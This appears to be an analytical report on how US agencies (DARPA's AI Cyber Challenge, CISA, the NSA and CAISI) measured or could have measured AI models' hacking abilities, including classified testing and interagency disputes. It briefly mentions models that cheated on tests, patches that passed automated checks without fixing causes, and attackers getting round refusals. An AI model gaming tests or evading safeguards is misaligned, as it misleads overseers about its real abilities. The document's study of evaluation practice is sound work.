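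DARPA's most quoted number is probably its cost of about $152 per task, which it compared with the hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars that companies pay outsiders for reporting a flaw. Carney's slides define the figure as the cost of each *successful* submission of any type, including a verdict on a warning. They list $359,000 in total spending on computing and models, which implies about 2,400 successes. Since the teams found only 54 planted flaws, DARPA must have counted many successes for the same flaw. One team, Lacrosse, submitted over 1,200 proofs of a single flaw before its system failed. If DARPA counted those, they make up about half the total.

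Dividing the spending by the 43 patched flaws gives about $8,300 per flaw. This overstates the cost per flaw for any one system, because seven teams were duplicating each other's work, but it is a fairer starting point than $152 for comparison with the reward a company pays once per flaw. Neither figure includes salaries.

### Testing a system and testing a model

DARPA scored whole systems rather than individual models. Each team chose its own models, usually several, and combined them with conventional tools and thousands of lines of its own code. The results therefore show which system worked best in the competition, but give little evidence of which model is better at hacking. A capability test of a named model is meant to keep everything else the same, as AISI did when it ran seven models on one simulated company network.

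Trail of Bits and 42-b3yond-6ug both had Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 among their three most-used models, yet Trail of Bits scored more than twice as many points. 42-b3yond-6ug was better at finding flaws, with 70 points to 52, but it lost most of its points for patches because of a bug in the code that submitted them. Trail of Bits stopped scoring partway through, probably because one project, the network analyser Wireshark, needed about a terabyte of disk space. Zhang and colleagues concluded that nobody could tell whether a low score came from weak technique, an outage or a poor strategy.

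The scores also can't show how much AI added, because DARPA had no comparison group without it. Zhang and colleagues later made that comparison using fuzzing, a decades-old technique that feeds a program altered inputs until something breaks. Fuzzing found 34 of the 63 planted flaws without a language model. The competitors' systems found 22 that fuzzing had missed, mostly in tasks that pointed to a recent change, where a language model could read the new code and work out what input would break it. AI therefore made a real difference, but a smaller one than "86 per cent found" suggests. Its advantage over fuzzing may be larger in practice, since the researchers ran the fuzzing in ideal conditions and aimed it at the parts of each program that contained flaws.

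Their other experiment came closer to a capability test. They gave Anthropic's Claude Code an input that triggered each flaw and the resulting crash report, then asked it for a patch. It correctly fixed 33 of the 63 flaws for about $120 in model fees. For another 20, it wrote patches that passed every automatic check but that human reviewers rejected, so a test using only automatic checks would have counted 53 fixes. Such patches stop the crash without fixing its cause, or subtly change what the program does. For example, one patch to an image library produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures.

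This tested only repair, since the hard work of finding the flaw was already done, and it took place after the product was on sale. DARPA could have run a similar test on every major model by keeping one team's system the same and swapping the model inside it. That would have added little to the cost of a competition with $29.5 million in prizes, but DARPA's goal was to produce tools for defenders, not to compare models.

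For that reason, DARPA required the finalists to release their systems as open-source software, although a machine that finds unknown flaws and proves them is also useful to an attacker. An institute worried about misuse would at least have wanted to test the systems for that risk first. The release initially helped neither attackers nor defenders much. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OSS-CRS*, found all seven systems largely unusable outside their original teams, because they depended on cloud infrastructure that no longer existed. Once the researchers had adapted the winning system to run elsewhere, it found ten previously unknown bugs in real projects, three of them serious.

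### How far the precedent goes

The two competitions are strong evidence that the American government was willing and able to measure automated hacking without an institute. In 2016 DARPA was already building isolated networks, writing new programs that no machine had encountered, and checking attacks automatically, all skills that institutes later needed. Its motive was also similar to theirs. Arati Prabhakar, DARPA's director at the time, said that the agency existed "to prevent technological surprise" (DARPA, 2016), and Britain gave its institute almost the same mission seven years later.

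The second competition also shows that AI companies would work with a defence agency, since Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 of model credit for the final. This slightly weakens the argument that developers needed a civilian intermediary before they would cooperate with the security services. Helping defenders with a model that is already on sale is inexpensive and brings good publicity. Letting an agency test an unreleased model is a much bigger concession, because the testers might find something that delays the launch.

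DARPA's competitions give little reason to think that it would have asked for that favour. Of the five features of institute testing, published results were the only one the competitions clearly had. They were also too infrequent to keep up with new models. DARPA closed the Cyber Grand Challenge after the 2016 final and announced nothing comparable for seven years. The AI Cyber Challenge then took two years from launch to final, and at the pace AISI has measured, the length of tasks that models can complete doubles several times in two years.

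Without the institutes, the AI Cyber Challenge would very probably still have gone ahead, and by August 2024 the public would have known that AI systems could find and patch flaws in important software. But developers would have had no government tests of their own models before release. To provide them, an agency with a lasting duty to follow the threat would have had to adopt DARPA's methods and use them to test models instead of teams.

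## CISA's exercises, pilots and guidance

CISA has a permanent duty to protect American infrastructure, whereas DARPA could stop measuring automated hacking when a competition ended. From late 2023, CISA wrote a plan for AI, tried out AI security tools and rehearsed responses to AI emergencies with technology companies. It measured very little of what models could do for an attacker, partly because the White House gave that job to others and partly because CISA saw AI as one more kind of software to secure.

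### The Roadmap of November 2023

CISA (2023) released its Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence on 14 November, about two weeks after President Biden signed an executive order on AI and twelve days after Britain launched its AI Safety Institute. The order required some of the actions in the Roadmap, so the Roadmap is poor evidence of what CISA would have done if politicians had not been worried about AI.

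In the Roadmap, CISA used "AI security" for three things: using AI to defend networks, protecting AI systems from attack, and dealing with people who use AI maliciously. Capability tests would fall under the third, but CISA apparently left testing attackers' tools to others. Its own plan for malicious use was to develop and buy tools that would make federal agencies and infrastructure more resilient, and to assess threats with partners who "develop, test, and evaluate AI tools".

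The plan had five parts, and CISA proposed a way to measure success in each:

| Part of the plan | Proposed measure of success |
|---|---|
| Use AI responsibly in CISA's own work | More responsible uses of AI tools |
| Help organisations adopt AI securely | Closer adherence to CISA's guidance |
| Protect critical infrastructure from malicious use of AI | Number of publications and engagements |
| Work with other agencies, allies and the public | Share of guidance written with partners |
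| Build AI expertise among staff | More expertise |

CISA called these measures notional and admitted that good measures of effectiveness were hard to find. The measure for malicious use is the weakest, because CISA could double its publications without learning whether attackers had become more capable. The Roadmap included an AI testbed and "continuous evaluation of AI models", but only to help CISA choose its own AI tools and run them safely.

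### The pilot of AI scanning tools

Biden's order also told the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, to try using AI to find and fix flaws in government systems. CISA ran a pilot to do this from late 2023 to early 2024. According to CISA's *Pilot for Artificial Intelligence Enabled Vulnerability Detection*, the pilot aimed to learn whether security products that use AI find flaws more effectively than those that don't. That was a better question than the British government's 2026 hackathons could answer, because they had no comparison group.

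CISA chose a task for which accuracy could be defined and tested, and limited the pilot to products available by the end of 2023, focusing on newer types such as those built on language models. Its staff used the products in CISA's regular security assessments of other federal bodies' networks, which could show whether the tools helped analysts in their normal work. They also used them in a controlled environment, where testers can know in advance which flaws exist and count the ones a tool misses.

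CISA found that AI worked best as a supplement to existing tools, not as a replacement. Analysts sometimes needed a lot of time to learn a new tool that might offer only a negligible improvement. Some tools also behaved unpredictably and were difficult to troubleshoot.

CISA's fact sheet names no products and gives no detection rates, so outsiders can't check the findings or repeat the comparison. The findings are believable for their time, since the systems in DARPA's August 2024 semifinal missed most of the planted flaws. But a year later the finalists found most of the flaws planted in the final, so a buyer still relying on CISA's findings by then would have been badly out of date. The report reached the White House on 26 July 2024, when the products in it had already been available for more than six months. CISA recognised the problem and said it would keep testing new tools.

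This pilot probably came closer to a capability test than any other work CISA published in those years, because defenders and criminals need much the same skill to find a flaw. But CISA was assessing finished products as a buyer would, with its own analysts using them on networks they had permission to examine. To test the danger from attackers, CISA would also have had to check whether the AI could exploit the flaws it found. CISA ran the pilot because the president had ordered it, so it is weak evidence that the agency would have started such work unprompted.

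### Two rehearsals and a playbook

In June 2024, CISA held the federal government's first tabletop exercise with industry on AI security incidents, at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through a hypothetical emergency without attacking any real systems. For four hours, more than 50 AI experts, including staff from OpenAI, Nvidia, the FBI and the NSA, worked through how their organisations would share information and respond together after a cyber incident involving an AI system. Sandy Reback of the security company Palo Alto Networks described the scenario as the compromise of a critical AI system, so the exercise apparently dealt with an attack on AI rather than an attack that used it.

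The second exercise, later that year, included infrastructure companies that were adding AI to their operations. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the participants tested a draft playbook for handling AI security incidents. The playbook was meant to help companies, government and foreign partners coordinate their response to these incidents. CISA had hoped to publish it by the end of 2024 and released it in January 2025.

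Such preparation is useful because when an AI system is compromised, the developer, its customers and the government each hold part of the evidence, and they lose time if they have never discussed who should call whom. But an exercise cannot show what a model can do, because whoever writes the scenario decides that in advance. If the organisers in 2024 had written a scenario in which an AI agent took over a company network unaided, they would still have needed a capability test to learn whether any model could do it.

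### AI testing as a kind of software testing

CISA's officials did not treat AI tests as a separate discipline because they regarded AI as a form of software. In the Roadmap they compared AI's security problems to those of earlier software, and CISA titled a presentation slide "AI is Powerful Software". Two of its officials made the argument most fully in a blog post, which Baksh (2024) dates to 26 November 2024 in *CISA urges use of traditional software evaluation framework for ‘red-teaming’ AI*.

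In that post, Spring and Bawa, in *AI Red Teaming*, start from red teaming, the practice of attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. AI red teaming, they argue, is one part of AI testing. AI systems are software, so AI testing is in turn one part of software testing, which engineers have been improving for over four decades. People who want a separate discipline for AI usually point to features that Spring and Bawa find in ordinary software too:

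- **Danger to life.** In 1986, flaws in the software of a radiotherapy machine, the Therac-25, led to several deaths. The cause was a race condition, an error that appears only when operations happen to run in the wrong order.
- **Unfamiliar conditions.** Software for automatic brakes has to cope with slippery roads and pedestrians who step out unexpectedly.
- **Unpredictability.** A small change in a prompt can produce a very different answer from an AI model. But a flaw found in the web server Nginx in 2021 meant that changing a byte or so of incoming data could give an attacker control of the machine.

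They conclude that AI testers should "avoid reinventing the wheel". This is sound advice about method, because software testers have long experience with unreliable test environments, and cheating models and a set-up error later distorted some of AISI's results.

One supporting point is wrong, though. Spring and Bawa call software "fundamentally probabilistic" and cite Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation. The theorem shows that no single procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. One can still prove such a property of a particular program. The theorem also holds for programs that involve no chance, so it does not show that software is probabilistic.

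The more serious weakness is that software tests and capability tests serve different purposes. Software testing checks whether a product is safe for the people who rely on it, while a capability test measures what the product lets an attacker do to others. The Therac-25 killed patients by malfunctioning, whereas a model that breaks into a hospital for a criminal has successfully done what its user asked. Spring and Bawa could reply that brakes are tested partly to protect pedestrians, who aren't users, but brakes, like the Therac-25, hurt people when they fail.

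The two kinds of result therefore call for different responses. Suppose a bank's red team tries 1,000 times to make a customer service chatbot reveal someone else's balance, and succeeds five times. The bank can fix the chatbot and run the test again. When AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview could take over a simulated company network, there was no bug to fix. Much of the skill involved is ordinary programming ability, which customers want. The developer can strengthen the safeguards or limit who gets the model, but it would need to know about the ability first, and a test of whether the product is fit for its purpose would not have been designed to find it.

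The argument works much better for safeguards. A rule that a model must refuse to help with break-ins is a specification, and a user who gets round it has found a failure in the usual sense. Institutes test safeguards as well as abilities, so CISA's approach covers part of their work. The definition of red teaming in Biden's order, which CISA copied into the Roadmap, was broader and included looking for risks from "misuse of the system". Spring and Bawa use a shorter definition, and none of their examples involves someone using a product to harm others.

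The work they describe for CISA follows from this view. CISA would contribute expertise to the taskforce on national security testing led by the US institute, help NIST write standards, and run technical security tests for organisations that already use AI. Some partners had begun to ask for such tests on large language models. CISA may therefore have done a fair amount of hands-on AI testing, but to find weaknesses for the system's owner. A month earlier, the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) had likewise told CISA to keep applying the institute's guidance, and given the classified tests of hacking ability to the NSA.

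CISA thus seems unlikely to have filled the institute's role. Without the institute, it would very likely still have tested AI systems for weaknesses, because its partners wanted that. But partners such as water companies have little use for a comparison of how well rival models can carry out attacks.

### A smaller agency gets a stronger model

CISA then lost much of its capacity to take on new work. *Trump administration planning major workforce cuts at CISA* (Temple-Raston and Smalley, 2025) reported in April 2025, from a source with direct knowledge, that the agency was planning to remove about 1,300 people, including around half of its full-time staff. The article also reported that the centre that analyses risks to infrastructure was expected to face significant cuts. By August 2026, nearly 1,000 employees, almost a third of the workforce, had left or been fired, according to *Lawmakers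 call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026).

The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, is strongly critical of the administration in *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), which adds that CISA had lost nearly all its senior career officials and had no Senate-confirmed director. The White House had also proposed cutting CISA's budget by a further $700 million.

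By September CISA was rebuilding, with about 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). Even if all of them joined, they would replace only about a quarter of the people who had left. CISA prioritized operational teams and regional staff. In October it set out a yearlong schedule for reviewing its services (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*).

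The cuts came too late to explain why CISA did so little capability testing in 2023 and 2024. But they make it less likely that CISA would have taken up the work in 2025, when models were becoming much better at hacking.

CISA also had to wait for the strongest model, getting access to Claude Mythos Preview about two months after Anthropic announced it. On 11 June 2026, *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (Kelley, 2026) reported that officials had considered having CISA scan federal networks with the model. Six days later, *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that CISA had received full access about a week earlier but still lacked clear guidance from the White House. The delay coincided with a dispute between Anthropic and the administration. Germany's BSI had also lacked access in April, so being in the same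 country as the developer was evidently not enough to secure early access.

Soon after getting access to Anthropic's Mythos, CISA's Attack Surface Evaluation team ran it on the source code of federal software in a pilot and found multiple vulnerabilities, according to *CISA uses Anthropic AI to hunt flaws in federal code* (Tarre, 2026), which relays a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. *Why the US cyber agency is using Anthropic's Mythos to audit government* (The News International, 2026) notes that the amount of code scanned was unconfirmed. Like the British hackathons, the pilot put a frontier model to practical use for defence. It suggests that a cyber agency with access to a model will use it to find flaws in its own government's software without an institute's guidance, but it is little evidence of whether the agency would also measure the model's usefulness to attackers.

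### Directives and a clearinghouse

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave CISA 30 days to issue binding directives on defending civilian federal systems. The order also directed CISA to help organisations such as rural hospitals and community banks get security tools, including advanced AI models where appropriate.

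A CISA directive encouraged federal agencies to fix flaws in order of demonstrable risk instead of treating them all alike, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, called for "ruthless prioritization" at a security conference that August, as AI was finding flaws faster than organisations could repair them.

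The order also led to Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws found with AI, which CISA runs with the Treasury and the Defense Department. Companies can take part voluntarily. Gold Eagle's staff and systems check whether a reported flaw is real and remove duplicates, which addresses the bottleneck in checking that the British teams met. They then pass the flaw to the software's maker through CISA's existing disclosure platform. Ordinary reports of flaws still go directly to that platform. Gold Eagle is also meant to tell system operators which repairs are most urgent.

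Trump's order gave CISA its first formal role in capability testing, as one of three bodies told to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability. The NSA's director decides which models pass the threshold and only has to consult CISA. The Brennan Center pointed out that the order did not explain where either agency would find the staff and resources for such tests, which is a bigger problem for CISA because the NSA had largely escaped the steep cuts.

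## The NSA's AI Security Center and the 2024 order to build classified tests

In October 2024, President Biden ordered the NSA to build classified tests of how well AI models hack, nineteen months before President Trump put the agency at the centre of model testing. The job went to the NSA's AI Security Center, which was then a year old and had published advice on protecting AI systems. The NSA probably knows more about breaking into networks than any other American agency, so it was the one most likely to test models without an institute's prompting.

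### A hub for protecting AI

General Nakasone placed the Center inside the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, the part of the NSA that works with private companies against foreign hackers. The AI Security Center brought together the agency's existing work on AI security. According to the U.S. Army, it was to become the focal point for "best practices, evaluation methodology and risk frameworks", so that national security agencies and defence contractors could adopt AI securely. The Washington Times (2023) described it as the NSA's main hub for "scrutinizing and testing AI".

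The center was therefore meant to test AI from the start, but both accounts link this testing to safe adoption. The NSA would examine AI tools before American officials relied on them, much as CISA tested AI systems on behalf of their owners. Nakasone also wanted to stop foreign spies from stealing American AI, and offered to help companies understand the threats to their intellectual property. The aims he announced did not include measuring how much AI helps attackers.

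The Center's first guidance, *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, came out in April 2024. It was for defence companies and owners of national security systems who run AI built by others. In the press release, the NSA (2024) described the Center's purpose slightly more broadly, including keeping the agency "in front of adversaries' tactics and techniques". Only a generous reading of that phrase would cover capability tests, on the grounds that an adversary's techniques may include using AI. The NSA also planned later guidance on model testing and red teaming, but such guidance only helps other people to test.

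The NSA came closest to hinting at an interest in attackers in September 2024, weeks before Biden's order. The Department of Defense's *AI Security Center Keeps DOD at Cusp of Rapidly Emerging Technology* reports that General Timothy Haugh, Nakasone's successor, said the NSA had a critical role in helping the government understand the risk of AI in adversaries' hands. The NSA could study that risk through its main work, intercepting adversaries' communications, so the remark doesn't show that it was testing models. That same month, in the NSA podcast episode *AI and the Future of National Security* (2024), the Center's chief, Tahira Mammen, talked about helping to secure AI deployment.

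### Who was to test what

Biden's order was part of the National Security Memorandum of 24 October 2024, also known as NSM-25. Section 3.3 set out two kinds of tests for frontier models, both voluntary for developers. The US AI Safety Institute, in the Commerce Department, would lead unclassified tests before release, covering hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and what models do on their own. Other agencies would add "complementary" classified tests in their own fields.

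| Who | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| NSA, through the AI Security Center | Develop classified testing of models' hacking ability | 120 days (21 February 2025) |
| Energy Department | Seek to develop testing for nuclear and radiological risks | 120 days (21 February 2025) |
| Energy Department | Finish the first such evaluations of a frontier model | 180 days (22 April 2025) |
| US institute | Pursue preliminary tests of at least two frontier models before release | 180 days (22 April 2025) |
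| Energy Department, Homeland Security and the US institute | Draw up a roadmap for classified chemical and biological tests | 210 days (22 May 2025) |

Biden told the NSA to build "rapid systematic classified testing" of models' capacity to "detect, generate, and/or exacerbate offensive cyber threats". The tests had to assess how far AI, "if misused", could accelerate offensive operations. Assessing this uplift went well beyond the Center's public remit of 2023. The Center was to do the work "in coordination with AISI", meaning the US AI Safety Institute.

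Section 3.3 also required any agency that tested AI systems for safety to share its findings with the US institute within 30 days. If a model could significantly harm public safety, the institute, a civilian standards body, would be the main channel for telling the developer and recommending a remedy, even if the NSA had found the problem in classified tests. The institute would also send the president a summary of safety findings at least once a year.

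However, the duty to share was subject to protections for classified information, which could have removed most of its value. An institute that learned only that the NSA had concerns about hacking could not have told a developer what to fix.

Biden also demanded less of the NSA than of the Energy Department. Energy had to evaluate a model within 30 days of receiving it and then report to the president every year, while the NSA only had to develop the capability to test models. Under the public wording, the NSA could have met its deadline by building a cyber range without ever testing a model on it. The memorandum also has a classified annex, which covers adversaries' use of AI among other things and may contain stricter instructions for the NSA.

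Outside experts saw problems with the arrangement at once. Colin Shea-Blymyer of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that it was unclear which duties belonged to the institute and which to expert agencies such as the NSA. The institute was supposed to coordinate the NSA's testing, but Shea-Blymyer noted that it had until then only developed guidance and best practices, and that it lacked significant funding and staff.

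### What secrecy adds

Testers who work publicly can use only what they can safely reveal. They build simulated companies with publicly known flaws or flaws written for the test. The NSA has three things these testers lack.

The NSA has its own hacking tools. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign that Anthropic detected gave Claude mostly open-source software. A state that connected the same model to better tools might have got further, and an agency with such tools can test how much further.

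The NSA also knows a good deal about real targets. A classified range could copy a particular military network, including its known weak points and its active monitoring. AISI's simulated company had no active monitoring when Mythos took it over.

The last advantage is knowledge of tradecraft, the working methods of skilled attackers. The NSA learns foreign hackers' methods from intelligence, so it can test whether a model could carry out steps that most defenders have never seen. Secret knowledge also helps with memorisation, because a model's training data cannot include a software flaw that only the NSA knows about.

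Suppose a model takes over an ordinary company's simulated network in eight of ten attempts in a public test. In classified tests on a copy of a military network, it fails all ten times without an intelligence service's tools but succeeds four times in ten with them. The public test would make the model look like a threat to everybody. Only the classified tests would show that criminals could do little with it against the military while a rival state could do a lot, and those findings call for different responses.

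### What secrecy costs

Even the public tests by AISI and DARPA had problems, including models that cheated, a set-up error and a miscount. The NSA's classified tests could have similar problems, and far fewer people would be able to notice them because outsiders can't check the tests.

Classified results also create problems for the developer. A company that is told its model is dangerous, but not what the model did, cannot properly fix the safeguards or argue that the testers were wrong. It may have no employees cleared to see the evidence.

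To test a model with secret tools, the NSA would also have to move it into a classified facility, because the model's developer could see any tools run on its own servers. But developers guard their models closely. Biden recognised this difficulty in his instructions to the Energy Department, which called for "technical and legal tooling" to transfer companies' models quickly and securely, though the public instructions to the NSA didn't mention it.

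Secretly testing an attack can also look like preparing for one. The memorandum called for safeguards to keep chemical and biological tests from being mistaken for weapons development, but it called for nothing similar for the NSA's tests. Such safeguards would have been awkward to promise, because the NSA has a legitimate interest in breaking into foreign networks.

An unclassified programme alongside the secret one makes up for some of these drawbacks if it publishes its findings. In June 2026 Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that the government had directed CAISI, as the US institute was by then called, to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. If the reports cited in his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) were right, outsiders would lose results they could have compared with the NSA's conclusions.

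### The TRAINS taskforce

The US institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce in November 2024 to coordinate this work. Besides the NSA and CISA, its first members included the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories, and the National Institutes of Health. NIST announced that the members would develop new test methods together and run joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises. The work would cover subjects including nuclear, chemical and biological security, hacking, and conventional military capabilities.

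Jessica Baweja, a psychologist at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, one of the ten laboratories, said the taskforce would let experts evaluate models before companies deploy them and work out whether people could use them for harm (PNNL (2024)).

By May 2026 TRAINS had participants from more than ten agencies, according to NIST, which did not name the newcomers. In slides from that March, NIST (2026) had listed only the original departments and agencies as current members. The others may have joined in the spring, when Mythos alarmed much of the government, or the slides may have been out of date.

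Almost nothing is known about what TRAINS has tested. The March slides name no model that the taskforce examined. They describe reports on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but attribute them to CAISI. One of the taskforce's goals was to pass findings to national security agencies "for use in their mission space", which would explain the lack of public information. In May 2026 leading American companies agreed to submit models for evaluation before release, and *US to evaluate upcoming models* reported that TRAINS would evaluate them. The article called the taskforce new although it was eighteen months old, an understandable mistake given how little it had made public.

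The NSA's membership in the TRAINS taskforce is good evidence that its staff had a formal route to people who test models. But an agency can belong to a taskforce just by sending someone to its meetings, so membership is weak evidence that NSA staff tested any models themselves.

### The deadline passes

The NSA's 120-day deadline fell on 21 February 2025, a month after Trump took office. The agency does not appear to have announced a finished capability, a result or a delay, so it is not publicly known whether it met the deadline.

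The Center's other output offers few clues about whether it has a secret testing programme. In May 2025 it published guidance on protecting the data that organisations use to train and run AI systems (NSA (2025)), the same kind of work it had done before the memorandum. An agency with a secret testing programme would still publish ordinary advice, so the guidance is hardly evidence against one. Horizon's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a mid-2026 overview by an organisation that places technical experts in government, is slightly better evidence because it cites reporting that the Center works with CAISI on evaluations.

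The public facts fit two explanations for why the June 2026 order told the NSA and two other bodies to develop a classified benchmark. The NSA may never have finished the tests Biden asked for. Or it may have had useful tests that couldn't sort models into those above and below a threshold, as the new order required. A test of whether a model can get into one copied network doesn't supply a cut-off for all models.

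The memorandum lasted longer than many people expected. After the 2024 election, LawAI, a legal research group, pointed out that Trump could rescind it on his first day in office, but that national security policy tends to survive a change of president. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day, but the memorandum stayed in force until June 2026, when the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded and replaced it. The instruction for the NSA to build classified tests therefore remained in force under the Trump administration for more than a year after its deadline.

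The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), called the old memorandum outdated and said it "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates". Removing the old memorandum ended the rule that agencies share results with the institute within 30 days and ended the institute's formal lead in unclassified testing. Horizon noted that the new memorandum does not mention the Commerce Department.

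It directs the NSA to use the Center to help willing companies protect their models, including from distillation, in which a rival trains a copy on a model's answers. That help may include joint red-team exercises and vetting a company's staff. The NSA and the director of national intelligence also had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national security AI, and the NSA is helping to plan more secure computing facilities and an AI test range. Most of this work concerns AI that the government wants to protect or rely on, so it is close to what Nakasone described in 2023. The task of measuring hacking ability is in the separate executive order.

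### Pulled in, or already on the way?

The origin of the 2024 order suggests that the politics of AI safety led the NSA into testing, and that the agency was not already heading there. Biden issued the memorandum to fulfil section 4.8 of Executive Order 14110, the AI order of October 2023, and CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* confirms that the executive order required it. The memorandum lists the NSA's task under managing risks to AI safety, security and trustworthiness. The agency had to coordinate with a safety institute, and nothing the Center had published before then was about measuring misuse. If this reading is right, nobody would have told the NSA to build such tests by February 2025 without the wider concern about AI safety.

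The memorandum also supports the other answer. Biden wrote that the directives "provide additional clarity on agencies' respective roles and responsibilities", which is how a president might divide up work that several agencies already expected to do. The Center had also opened a month before the executive order, with evaluation among its duties. The 120-day deadline is weak evidence that the White House thought the NSA had a head start. That is very little time to build a testing programme from nothing, but the Energy Department got the same deadline for a different and very demanding task, so the drafters may have chosen the number arbitrarily.

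The growth of the NSA's role after the safety mandate disappeared is more informative. Trump revoked the executive order, the institute lost "safety" from its name, and the memorandum ceased to apply in June 2026. If concern about AI safety had been all that kept the NSA involved, its role should have shrunk. Its growth is strong evidence that by 2026 the NSA needed no safety agenda to justify testing models. It is much weaker evidence about 2024, because Mythos had appeared in the meantime and given the government a new and more urgent reason to test.

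### The NSA as a customer

The NSA also has its own motive, since it wants to use the models. "We want access to all the models," its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in August 2026, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). Kosiba said the agency had used AI in various forms for decades, and that the newest models' capabilities had changed the situation.

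By then the NSA was already using versions of Mythos experimentally. Defense One, citing a New York Times report based on current and former officials, says the agency was using Mythos to test the defences around American military networks. It was also evaluating how well Mythos could identify weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. This second use is very close to a capability test, because it measures how well a named model does part of an attacker's job, but on real adversaries' systems instead of an imaginary company's.

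The AI Security Center began by protecting AI systems, was later ordered to measure their misuse, and has since been drawn into helping deploy them. In May 2026 the NSA and Cyber Command (the military's hacking force, led by the same commander) set up a task force to put commercial models on their most highly classified networks. Most of the task force's technical expertise was to come from the Center, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, which summarises a Politico report.

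Biden's memorandum was meant to keep these jobs separate. It left each agency free to evaluate models it might buy, even before release, and gave the institute no role in judging whether a model suited the government's own national security work. The NSA could therefore have tested models as a customer in 2024 without a new order, and it may have done so.

A customer and a safety tester can run the same experiment and want opposite things from it. If a model is excellent at finding flaws in hardened networks, the safety tester will want the developer to strengthen its safeguards and perhaps delay its release. The customer will want a copy without the safeguards, and would prefer that rival states didn't learn how capable it is. The customer can also stop testing after finding the best model, while the safety tester has to keep testing weaker ones because criminals use whatever they can get.

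The NSA's motive as a customer has the advantage of not depending on who is president. It lasted through the Pentagon's legal dispute with Anthropic, during which the NSA obtained exceptions that let it keep working with the company. But it does depend on access, and parts of the NSA temporarily lost Mythos 5 when the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic.

For these reasons, the NSA would very probably have measured how well models hack once they were good enough to be worth using, even if Biden had never signed the memorandum. The memorandum probably had a narrower effect. It made misuse an explicit subject of the tests, may have brought systematic testing forward by a year or more, and required the NSA to share its results with a civilian body that would talk to developers. Sharing results was the change that a signals intelligence agency was least likely to make voluntarily.

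In September 2026 the NSA's leaders began replacing its directorates with five "mission centers", one of them for AI, to get intelligence to the battlefield faster. Matishak (2026) reported in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* that it was still unclear what would happen to the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which houses the AI Security Center.

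## The 2026 order that put the NSA in charge of judging models

The NSA was already trying out Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, when officials in Washington began to argue over which agency should test the strongest models. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which had the NSA's director decide whether a model's hacking ability was great enough to require special handling. By then CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, had already been signing agreements with developers and testing their models for almost two years.

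### More than 40 evaluations

CAISI's access to unreleased models depended on voluntary agreements. It signed the first with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. On 5 May 2026 it announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. That is an average of about two a month if all of them took place after August 2024. NIST did not say how many covered hacking, and some may have taken place after the models were released, which the agreements also allow.

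Developers often gave CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards weakened or removed. Testers need these versions because a model that refuses to help with a break-in can look harmless even if it is capable of it, and an attacker may find a way around the refusal. The agreements also allowed tests in classified environments, and evaluators from other agencies could take part. An NSA specialist could therefore have tested an unreleased model in a secure facility on terms that CAISI had negotiated, though NIST did not say whether any had.

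The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests, and some leading developers had signed no agreement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

In late April, Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reported that the NSA and CAISI both had access to Mythos Preview, while CISA did not. It is not publicly known whether the NSA got the model through CAISI or directly from Anthropic. If Anthropic provided it directly, the NSA could already get a restricted model from at least one company without CAISI's help.

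### The fight between Commerce and the intelligence agencies

In May the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, proposed a new centre for evaluating models under the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies. Commerce officials resisted. One person called the dispute a "knife fight", according to Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, in *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*. Three days after announcing its new agreements, CAISI removed the announcement from its website. *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026) reports that the Washington Post attributed the removal to "sensitivity" from the White House.

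The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* says that a third faction, made up of pro-industry aides, was also involved, and that Trump dropped a planned order at the last minute. Horizon cites reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, had stepped in to delay it. An earlier draft reportedly gave the government 90 days to review a model, compared with 30 in the final version.

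Some people outside the administration thought both the intelligence agencies and Commerce should have a role. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for the NSA not to have early access to the most capable hacking tools, but also wanted Commerce involved, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). Uren also thought the intelligence agencies should help where they had the expertise, but not be solely responsible for assessing models.

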